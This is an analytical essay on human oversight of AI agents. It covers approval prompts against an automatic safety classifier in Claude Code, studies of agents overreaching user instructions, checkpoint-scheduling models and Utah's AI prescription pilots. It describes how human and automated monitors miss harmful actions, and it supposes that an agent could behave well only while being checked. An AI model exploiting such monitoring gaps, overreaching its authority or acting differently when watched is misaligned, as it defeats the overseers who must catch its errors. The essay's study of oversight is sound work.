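| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column matters most for deciding whether to keep a human behind the check. Of the 116 commands that the check let through, testers stopped six, or about 5%. The testers would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. Together, a tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

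In the earlier example, a ten-second review costs $0.25, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad action that would cost $10,000. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions saves an average of $1.36 per prompt, so the review is worth its cost when there is no other protection. Behind the automatic check, the same review saves only about $0.06 and still costs $0.25. The prompt now costs more than it saves because people were missing most of the dangerous commands and a cheaper reviewer could catch nearly all the ones they caught, not because the agent's own error rate fell.

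### Why people missed so much

Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) offers one explanation. People who only watch a machine lose both the skill to take over and the awareness of what is going on. Of the two, only lost awareness can explain a drop within one session, because nobody forgets so quickly what a destructive command looks like.

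The visual search research described earlier, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, suggests the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. After approving 50 harmless ones in a session, a tester had reason to expect that the next would be harmless too.

Neither explanation accounts for the testers missing about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, before much fatigue could build up. In visual search, rarity alone led to a far lower miss rate. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their own work. They may also have had no reason to look for danger, whereas people in a search experiment know what they are looking for. The decline to 5% may also have a different explanation. People who click through prompts without reading may reach 50 of them sooner, so the late group could contain more careless testers.

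People caught a much higher share of bad actions in an experiment where those actions were far more common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. This fits the idea that people look harder when problems are common. But Yan also described each action in plain language, and participants made only 18 decisions, so the frequency of bad actions is not the only difference from Anthropic's study.

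Yan's results also suggest that people may not decide well even after a machine has filtered out the routine requests. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, even though these now made up most of the requests they saw. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreaching, and some participants may have been glad to have the assistant phone the airport or buy $12 of travel insurance. Still, over a third of those asked in this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

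### How well the result holds up

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and paid for the study, had reasons to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, although busy teams may have been quicker to adopt it. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Yan cites an outside test of automatic checks, AmPermBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous requests on which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorization.

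A bigger problem for the comparison is that the testers had no files of their own to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a destructive command on a machine built for a study may have correctly judged that little was at stake.

Using unfamiliar projects also removed people's main advantage over the classifier, which is knowing what they meant by their own instructions. The classifier's typical mistake in March was to misjudge what the user had consented to, which the user can often tell immediately. The experiment planted obviously dangerous commands in projects the testers didn't own, so it provides little evidence about how well people catch an agent that has misunderstood them.

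Anthropic's comparison of real sessions avoids these problems because the users were doing their own work. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

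Those are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. Many manual-mode users had rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, so a person may never have seen some of the harmful actions in the manual group. A model graded the sessions, with no published check of its accuracy on them.

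The experiment and the session comparison have different weaknesses, but both suggest that the automatic check does better than a typical user. How much better is much less certain. Neither study included people who had the time and instructions to review properly, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the check can replace such reviewers. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

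The arithmetic supports that advice. Suppose a careful reviewer spends a minute on each action, at a cost of $1.50, and stops 90% of the bad actions that the check misses. If 1 in 1,000 actions is bad before the check is applied, the review pays for itself when a bad action would cost more than about $15,000. Few commands in an ordinary coding session could do that much damage, but a change to a live payment system could.

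However, switching the prompts back on doesn't make users careful. Anthropic's documentation suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. The testers were manually approving commands in unfamiliar code, and they stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones.

### Whether better design would help

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that such failures come from how companies build and deploy agents, and don't show that human oversight is inherently futile. Users of today's systems have to pursue their own goal, follow a stream of actions that arrives faster than they can read it, and foresee the consequences of each one. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to group related actions into one reviewable batch, leave routine checks to software, and sometimes make the reviewer commit to a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also want employers to schedule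 breaks, rotate reviewers, and stop rewarding people for sheer volume of output.

They also warn that if companies train agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later agents would be harder to review, even if they made no more mistakes than earlier ones.

The evidence that better interfaces restore a reviewer's judgment is mixed at best. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. In the last one, a new interface showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed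 a hidden defect. More attention would not have helped them much unless they also knew what to check.

Mitchell and colleagues partly expected this objection. They agree that better tools are necessary but argue that they are not enough, because explanations help only people who are still thinking critically, and can make people trust an agent more than they should. Their case therefore depends largely on the organizational measures, which neither Anthropic's experiment nor the interface studies tested. Anthropic compared its check with people reviewing a stream of raw commands, which is a weak form of human review.

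Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, which would help settle the matter. Reviewers who miss too many would get a break or retraining. Anthropic's dangerous prompt was a planted error of this kind. A company could run the same test on its own engineers, using projects they know and care about, to measure how often the reviewers it depends on catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

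## An experiment on how often users should check a multi-step agent

Claude Code's prompts concerned single actions. On a long task, someone also has to decide how many steps the agent should take before a person checks its work. Frequent checks use up attention, but if checks are rare, an early mistake can spoil everything built on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. The Georgia Tech group modeled the time a user spends on an agent's errors, then tested the resulting schedules on 48 people.

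### How users look for an agent's mistakes

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, including booking a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. On four of the five, participants checked the work only at the end, and most followed a sequence that Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They compared the final screen with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they went back to the beginning, read forward to the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that step on. All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 a diagnosis and 33 a correction.

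Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Participants didn't like checking every step either, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

### Finding the best places to stop

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let E(i) be the expected time the user still needs from step i under the best schedule. If confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing take the same time at every step, the expected time with the next check at j is

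C(i, j) = t_confirm + P(i, j)·E(j) + Σ f(m)·[(m − i)·t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1)·t_redo + E(m − 1)]

P(i, j) is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right, in which case the user carries on from j. The sum covers each step m that could be the first wrong one, which has probability f(m). If m is the first wrong step, the user reads m − i steps to find the error and explains the fix. The agent then redoes steps m to j, and the last verified step becomes m − 1. E(i) is the smallest C(i, j) over all possible j, and E is zero once the user has verified the last step.

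Dynamic programming solves the end of the task first and reuses the answer for earlier steps. The paper's example has five steps, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Each confirmation, diagnosis and redo takes one unit of time. Correction time doesn't affect the comparison, because someone has to correct every error under any schedule. With only step 5 left, the user spends one unit on confirmation. In 15% of cases the user also spends two units on diagnosis and redo, and then faces the same situation again. The expected time from this point is therefore E(4) = 1 + 0.15·(2 + E(4)), which gives about 1.53 units. With steps 4 and 5 left, checking after each step takes 3.06 units on average, and checking only at the end takes 2.39. The algorithm keeps the single check and repeats the calculation with steps 3 to 5 left.

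For a user who has verified step 1, Zhou and colleagues report that the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5. The printed recursion doesn't quite give that result. From step 2, going straight to the end comes to 3.2 units and stopping to check at step 3 comes to 3.7, where lower is better, so the published example may come from a slightly different calculation.

### The test with 48 participants

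For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent so that they could control its speed and its mistakes. Participants supervised it as it shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked. They did each type of task once with a check only at the end and once with the model's intermediate checks, with the error in the same place both times.

Participants took 229 seconds per task with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with a check only at the end. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. In a survey, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

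Most of the time saved was waiting time. Across both conditions, the agent's execution took up 78% of the total, and users spent only about 54 seconds per task confirming and diagnosing. Intermediate checks cut diagnosis time by 17% and redo time by 22%, but increased confirmation time. If the 22% applies to all of the agent's execution time, users waited about 48 seconds less, diagnosed for 4 seconds less and confirmed for roughly 16 seconds more, so their own work increased by about 12 seconds. That helps someone who watches the agent while it runs, but not someone who does other work in the meantime.

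Errors were also more common in the experiment than in the model. At the accuracies Zhou and colleagues chose, about a third of shopping and image-editing runs would contain no error, but they planted an error in six of each participant's seven trials, including all the runs they compared for time. On a run without an error, an extra check can only add time. If it adds about 12 seconds, as it did after a late error, the average saving disappears once fewer than one run in four contains an error, and an agent that reliable would need a different schedule.

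### How the schedule changes with accuracy

Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task to find how often users should check the agent. They assumed that each confirmation took ten seconds, diagnosis took three seconds per step, and redoing work took ten seconds per step. When each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the check at the end remained.

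At 99% accuracy per step, 15% of 16-step runs still contain an error. The model requires a final review at any accuracy, so it offers no basis for deciding when to drop that review.

The number of checks mattered more than their exact position. In another simulation, where each step had a set probability of becoming a checkpoint, the best random policy was only slightly slower than the optimized schedule. But all steps of a task were equally reliable in that comparison. When four steps in the middle had a success rate of 75% and the rest had 90% or 95%, the model concentrated its checks around the four weaker steps.

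Several assumptions limit these results. The model applies only when right and wrong are clearly different, but two participants in the first study were unsure whether the agent had made a mistake by booking a more expensive hotel with better transport links. The model also assumes that errors persist, so an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would need fewer checks. Finally, it treats a wrong click and a deleted file as different only in the time they take to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

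The model also assumes that users never miss an error, so once they approve a step, it treats everything before that step as correct. But participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials in the first study. The model also spaces checks further apart when diagnosis gets faster. With an interface like the one in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which made people faster but hardly more accurate, it would therefore schedule fewer checks, even though users would miss about as many errors at each one.

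The agent's accuracy in the experiment is out of date. Zhou and colleagues derived it from their own early runs of agents and describe it as consistent with multi-step benchmarks, where they put accuracy at about 30%. They name GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 as current models. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 maths problems, each dependent on the one before. The model got the final answer right in 65 of 70 chains, in a single call and with no checks. That corresponds to about 99.5% accuracy per problem, and at that level the simulated schedule keeps only the final check. Maths problems differ from web tasks, but an experiment with a current agent on tasks of 8 to 16 steps would probably find intermediate checks much less useful.

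But people now give agents much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would still go wrong in about 63% of 200-step tasks, so the number of checks depends on how the failure rate per step compares with the length of the task.

### The square-root rule

For long runs it is easier to count hours than steps. Suppose a person checks the agent's work every T hours. Each check costs a + b·T, where a is a fixed cost, such as the time it takes to stop other work and recall what the agent is doing, and b is the cost of reading one hour of the agent's output. Failures arrive at a rate of λ per hour, and each hour of work after a failure wastes w. A failure happens on average halfway between two checks, so it wastes w·T/2. The total cost per hour is

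a/T + b + λwT/2

Longer intervals spread the fixed cost over more hours but waste more work after each failure. Setting the derivative, −a/T² + λw/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T* = √(2a/(λw))

The reading cost, b, has no effect on T*, because the reviewer reads the same amount in total however it is divided up.

Engineers have long used this rule. Young derived it in 1974 for computers that save their state at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy the whole computation. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler derivation. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same square-root rule for equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects it. An agent that builds on its own unnoticed mistake is closer to this equipment than to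 a computer that crashes.

Suppose each check has a fixed cost of $15, which is ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $90 an hour, and an hour of wasted work costs $30. If the agent fails once every 8 hours on average, T* is √(2·15/(0.125·30)) = √8, or about 2.8 hours. Fixed costs and wasted work then come to $5.30 an hour each. The two are always equal at the best interval, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains for computers. If the estimated failure rate is wrong by a factor of four, the user checks twice or half as often as they should, which raises the sum of the two costs by only 25%.

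The rule also explains the simulated image-editing schedule. An error adds 13 seconds per step, ten for redoing the work and three for diagnosis, and each confirmation takes ten seconds. The best interval is about four steps at 91% accuracy and 12 at 99%. At 99% accuracy, one check at the end of a 16-step task takes slightly less time than two evenly spaced checks.

If nobody can tell where the failure began, the agent has to redo everything since the last check. The average loss doubles, so the 2 under the square root disappears and the best interval in the example falls to 2.0 hours. Zhao and colleagues tested this version on GPT-6 Astra, using 16-step arithmetic chains on which it erred in about 4.9% of steps. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Among the intervals they tried, those with the lowest total were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. The best interval doubled each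 time the number of calls per check quadrupled, as the rule predicts. Software did the checking and never missed an error, so the experiment supports the arithmetic but doesn't test human reviewers.

### When the rule fails

The square-root rule is an approximation that works when failures are rare within one interval. *Inspection Policies* gives two exact conditions, one for minimizing the expected cost up to the discovery of the first failure and one for minimizing the cost per hour over many failures. In the example, these give intervals of 2.7 and 3.2 hours, close to the rule's 2.8. For an agent that fails once an hour, the rule gives 1 hour, but the exact conditions give 0.9 and 1.7. *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016) reports that, for a refined version of Young's formula, the interval plus the time for a check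 should be less than half the average time between failures. An agent that fails every 8 hours is within this limit, but one that fails every hour is not.

The rule also assumes a constant failure rate, which agents may not have. If a team knows which parts of a task are harder, it can check those parts more often. The frequency of checks should be proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so a phase with four times as many failures per hour should get twice as many checks per hour.

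Some errors take time to show. A poor database design may look fine until the agent has written several hours of code on top of it. Saxena and colleagues found that when errors take very long to detect, the best interval between checks is at least as long as the detection delay. If a flaw becomes visible only after six hours, a user who checks after 2.8 hours will probably approve it.

Reviewers also miss errors that are visible. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) extends the theory to inspectors who overlook a failure with probability m. Checks should then be more frequent by a factor of √((1 + m)/(1 − m)). A reviewer who misses half of all failures should check every 1.6 hours instead of every 2.8. For one who misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the interval is about 46 minutes. More frequent checks help here because a failure keeps wasting work until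 someone finds it, and each check is another chance to stop the loss. This explains the apparent conflict with the earlier result that a worse reviewer makes a checkpoint worth less. But the formula assumes that missing a failure once doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss it again. A reviewer who didn't understand a mistake the first time will probably miss it again, and more frequent checks would then only add work and fatigue.

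The rule doesn't apply to a single destructive action either. It assumes that damage grows the longer a failure goes unnoticed, but an unrecoverable deletion does all its damage at once.

### Longer tasks and the cost of reading

Suppose the agent improves from one failure every 8 hours to one every 32. The best interval doubles, from 2.8 to 5.7 hours, because it grows with the square root of the time between failures. If the tasks stay the same, the reviewer makes half as many checks. But people tend to give better agents longer tasks. If tasks also grow from 8 hours to 32, the number of checks per task doubles, from about 2.8 to 5.7. Here is the full calculation, assuming that the reviewer needs four minutes to read an hour of the agent's work, so that b is $6:

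| | One failure per 8 hours, 8-hour task | One failure per 32 hours, 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 2.8 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Checks per task | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Fixed cost of checks, per hour of work | $5.30 | $2.65 |
| Wasted work, per hour of work | $5.30 | $2.65 |
| Reading, per hour of work | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Reviewer's cost per task | $90 | $277 |

When the agent fails a quarter as often, human attention per hour of work falls by less than 25%. Reading rises from about half of the reviewer's cost to more than two-thirds. If failures became rarer still, the fixed cost and the wasted work would shrink toward zero, but the reviewer would still spend $6 reading each hour of output.

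The balance between a and b depends on the kind of work. Approving a plan takes little reading, because a plan for a week's work may not be much longer than a plan for a day's, while reviewing code line by line takes a lot. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the average confirmation was 38% shorter with intermediate checks because each covered fewer steps, so reading took up a good part of the time even there. Zhao and colleagues show that when a check takes no fixed effort, only effort proportional to the number of steps it covers, the best policy is to check after every step.

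Participants in the 48-person experiment found long logs disorienting, so long stretches of work may also be harder to review per hour than short ones. We can allow for this by adding g·T² to the cost of a check. The best interval becomes √(a/(g + λw/2)), which can't exceed √(a/g) however rare failures are. With g at $1, the two intervals in the table shrink to 2.3 and 3.2 hours, and even an almost perfect agent would need a check every 3.9 hours if someone had to read all its work. Reading costs fall with reliability only when the reviewer reads a sample instead of everything, as doctors do in the later stages of a prescription pilot in Utah.

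## Utah's AI prescription pilots, from full review to sampling

Utah is reducing human review of AI-issued prescriptions in stages. At first, physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. They then review prescriptions after patients have them, and finally review only a sample. Factories have long moved from full inspection to sampling in the same way, and the statistics they use show that a few hundred cases without an error prove little about rare errors.

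### How the pilots work

Nolla Health's AI began issuing new acne prescriptions on 5 October 2026. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay a $4.99 subscription, give their health history and upload photos of their face. The AI then picks from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Under rules Utah calls hard stops, it may not prescribe pills and must refuse or refer certain patients, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

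Prescribing normally requires a medical licence. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax state rules for a limited time to see how a product performs. The office's 12-month agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is explicitly not an endorsement. It bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

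An earlier pilot, live since January 2026, lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew clinicians' existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and, separately, with its denials, so the state can look for both unsafe approvals and needless denials.

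The published accounts of Nolla's stages differ. The table compares the version in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with the stricter one in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| | Doctronic, original agreement | Nolla, according to the press | Nolla, according to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each one, until at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" |
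| Physicians review after issue | Next 1,000 patients, every decision | Next 500 patients, daily | Weekly |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | Weekly | At least 10% a month |

Reviewing a prescription after it is issued can shorten the harm from a bad one but can't prevent it, so it averts less harm than requiring approval beforehand.

The state has since tightened Doctronic's first threshold. Physicians must now approve 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance, rather than 250 in total. The original list had five drugs that prevent blood clots, and wrongly renewing one could lead to a stroke or serious bleeding. Under the old rule, if requests had been spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the first 250 would have been for those drugs.

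### Results so far and the medical board's objection

The only public results are early ones from Doctronic. About three months after launch, the office posted an update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The update omits the number of prescriptions and the agreement rate, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from it.

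On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, signed a letter urging it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They objected that the AI would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The board also said the state should have consulted it, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. Officials invited the board to review the agreement rates with them. A working group of board members now meets regularly with the office.

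The state mainly argued that the pilot was safe because physicians still read everything, but the board worried about what would happen when they stopped. The officials said Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before it advances, so the dispute is over how much evidence is needed to show that.

Federal law is a separate problem. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)

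### Acceptance sampling

A factory that receives a shipment of parts, called a lot, can test a sample instead of every part. It chooses a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, A, which is the largest number of defects it will tolerate in the sample. If inspectors find more than A defects, the factory rejects the lot or inspects all of it. When the lot is much larger than the sample and a share p of its parts is defective, the chance of acceptance is

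P(accept) = Σ C(n, x)·p^x·(1 − p)^(n − x), summed over x = 0 to A

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x parts out of n. Plotted against p, this gives the operating characteristic curve. With a perfect test, the curve would drop straight from 1 to 0 at the worst tolerable defect rate. Real curves slope, so factories reject some good lots and accept some bad ones. A larger sample makes the curve steeper.

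Utah's 95% agreement requirement works like an acceptance number. If we count each disagreement between the AI and a physician as a defect, the AI may have up to 5 in 100 cases, or up to 25 in 500:

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing on 100 cases | Chance of passing on 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 4% | 79% | 89% |
| 5% | 62% | 55% |
| 8% | 18% | under 1% |
| 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

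Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If the AI's true agreement rate were exactly 96%, it would have about a one-in-five chance of failing on 100 cases. An AI with a true rate of 92% would have nearly a one-in-five chance of passing. With 500 cases, the 92% AI would almost certainly fail, so it matters a good deal whether Nolla advances after 100 patients or after "hundreds of cases".

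The acceptance number for missed hard stops is zero, but the AI can only miss one when a patient should be stopped. If such patients make up 5% of applicants, 500 cases contain about 25 of them, and an AI that misses 4% of hard stops would still have a 36% chance of catching all 25.

Disagreement is also a poor measure of error. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. When experts reviewed the mismatched diagnoses, they judged the AI's better in 36.1% of them. A physician and an AI can also agree on the wrong treatment, which is counted as a success in an agreement rate.

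### The rule of three

As the first section explained, when n independent cases contain no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true error rate at roughly 3/n. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper bound is about 3% after 100 cases without an error and 0.6% after 500. For renewals of clot-preventing drugs, the exact formula would have given a bound of 39% after six without an error, and it gives 1.2% after 250. The true rate may be far below the bound, but an error-free record alone can't show that.

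Whether an error rate bound of 0.6% is low enough depends on how much harm an error causes. Suppose a physician's review costs $5 and catches half of all errors. If a bad acne prescription causes $200 of harm, the break-even error rate is 5%, and even 100 cases without an error would justify dropping the review. If an error with a heart or clotting drug causes $1 million of harm, the break-even rate is 1 in 100,000. Showing that the error rate is below that takes about 300,000 cases without an error, or about 474,000 cases if there is one error.

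No pilot of this size can supply such numbers. If an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 10% of them, reviewing 300,000 would take 250 years. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Even if none of those cases had contained a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.03%, which is 30 times too high when an error could cause $1 million in harm. A company that wants to drop review for such drugs would need another kind of evidence, such as proof that simple software reliably blocks the most dangerous combinations.

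### Dodge's plan for continuous production

Acceptance sampling suits shipments, but an AI that prescribes every day produces no natural lots. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for continuous production in 1943. Under it, inspectors check every item until they find i good ones in a row, then check only a random fraction, f. When they find a defect, they go back to checking every item until they again find i good ones in a row.

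If the error rate is steady at p, the long-run share of items that inspectors check is

F = f/(f + (1 − f)·(1 − p)^i)

Inspectors correct the defects they find, so the share of all items that go out defective is p·(1 − F). With a streak of 100 and a sampling fraction of 10%, this gives:

| True error rate | Share reviewed | Share that goes out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
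| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The plan doesn't require knowing the error rate in advance. A process with more errors breaks its clean streaks sooner, so inspectors spend more time checking everything. The share that goes out wrong is at most about 1.1% at any steady error rate. Most of the review goes to the systems that need it, which is what Utah hopes to achieve.

Utah's version has weaker provisions for returning to full review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians resume approving every prescription after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach. If a physician finds a wrong prescription in the sample, that case gets a closer look, but full review does not automatically resume. Physicians may therefore find several errors before one harms a patient severely enough to restore full review.

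If Dodge's rule were copied exactly, with every disagreement counted as a defect, a true disagreement rate of 4% would leave physicians reading 87% of prescriptions. Returning to full review only after a missed hard stop or an error above a set severity would keep most of the protection without triggering full review over minor disagreements, such as which of two creams to prescribe.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

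The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming thought that factories often had no good reason to inspect only a sample of their parts. His rule compares the defect rate with k₁/k₂, where k₁ is the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ is the cost of letting a defective part into the product. A factory should inspect nothing if even its worst lot has a defect rate below k₁/k₂, and everything if even its best lot has a rate above it.

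This is the break-even rate from the first section, applied to whole lots and assuming the inspector never misses a defect. If p is the same for every part, either every inspection saves more than it costs or none does, so inspecting only 10% of parts is never the cheapest choice.

Sampling can't sort good lots from bad ones in such a process either. When every part has the same independent chance of being defective, the number of defects in a sample is statistically independent of the number in the rest of the lot, so a bad sample is no evidence that the rest of the lot is worse than average.

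The rule works only if the error rate is known to stay on one side of the break-even point. If break-even is 1% and the rate moves between 0.1% and 5%, inspecting nothing is right in some months and expensive in others. Deming still wanted factories that had stopped inspecting to check small samples, because otherwise they would not notice if the error rate changed.

The better argument for Utah's last stage is that reviewing a 10% sample lets the state check whether the AI still performs as it did when physicians approved every prescription. The sample itself can catch at most about 10% of errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, its error rate jumps from 0.1% to 5%, and each error costs $200. The jump costs about $9,800 a month. Reviewing 100 prescriptions costs $500, and physicians who catch only half of the errors they review still have a 92% chance of finding at least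 one in the first month.

This monitoring doesn't become less useful as the AI improves. A system that has made no errors for a year can still get worse after an update, and the sample size needed to detect the decline depends on how much worse it gets, not on how good it was before.

### Where an AI agent differs from a production line

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes human oversight among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It accepts that people may relax approval requirements for an agent that has performed reliably. A factory can usually assume that a machine hasn't changed since it was tested last month, but that assumption is much less safe for an AI agent.

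A model update can abruptly change how the AI prescribes, and the earlier clean cases then describe a system no longer in use. Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, yet its original phases count patients in total rather than per version of the system. Dodge's ceiling of 1.1% also fails if the AI changes, because it assumes a steady error rate. In the worst case, the AI makes no errors while physicians check everything and gets every prescription wrong once they sample. With a 10% sample, an average of nine bad prescriptions would go out before physicians found the tenth and returned to full review for another 100. About 8% of all prescriptions would go out wrong.

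An update could produce something like this by accident. An agent that can detect when people are checking it could also do so deliberately, though nothing suggests that either company's system does. Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

Errors also come in clusters. If the AI misreads one kind of rash, it will probably do so in every patient who has that rash. Suppose 500 cases fall into 50 groups of ten similar patients, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Survey statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1)·0.5, or 5.5. The 500 cases then carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.6% to just over 3%.

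A single error rate also doesn't show how severe the errors are. An unnecessary cream and a dangerous dose each count as one error, though the dose may do a thousand times as much harm. Utah partly addresses this by excluding controlled drugs, emergencies and unstable patients from the pilots, and by counting hard stops separately from ordinary disagreements. The change to Doctronic's medication groups follows the same logic.

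The upper bound on the error rate also depends on how many errors the physicians catch. If they catch only half, a clean record of 100 cases leaves a bound of about 6% instead of 3%. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the bound would be about 22%. Physicians should do much better, because they are trained to review prescriptions and know what they are looking for, but neither pilot has published its physicians' catch rate.

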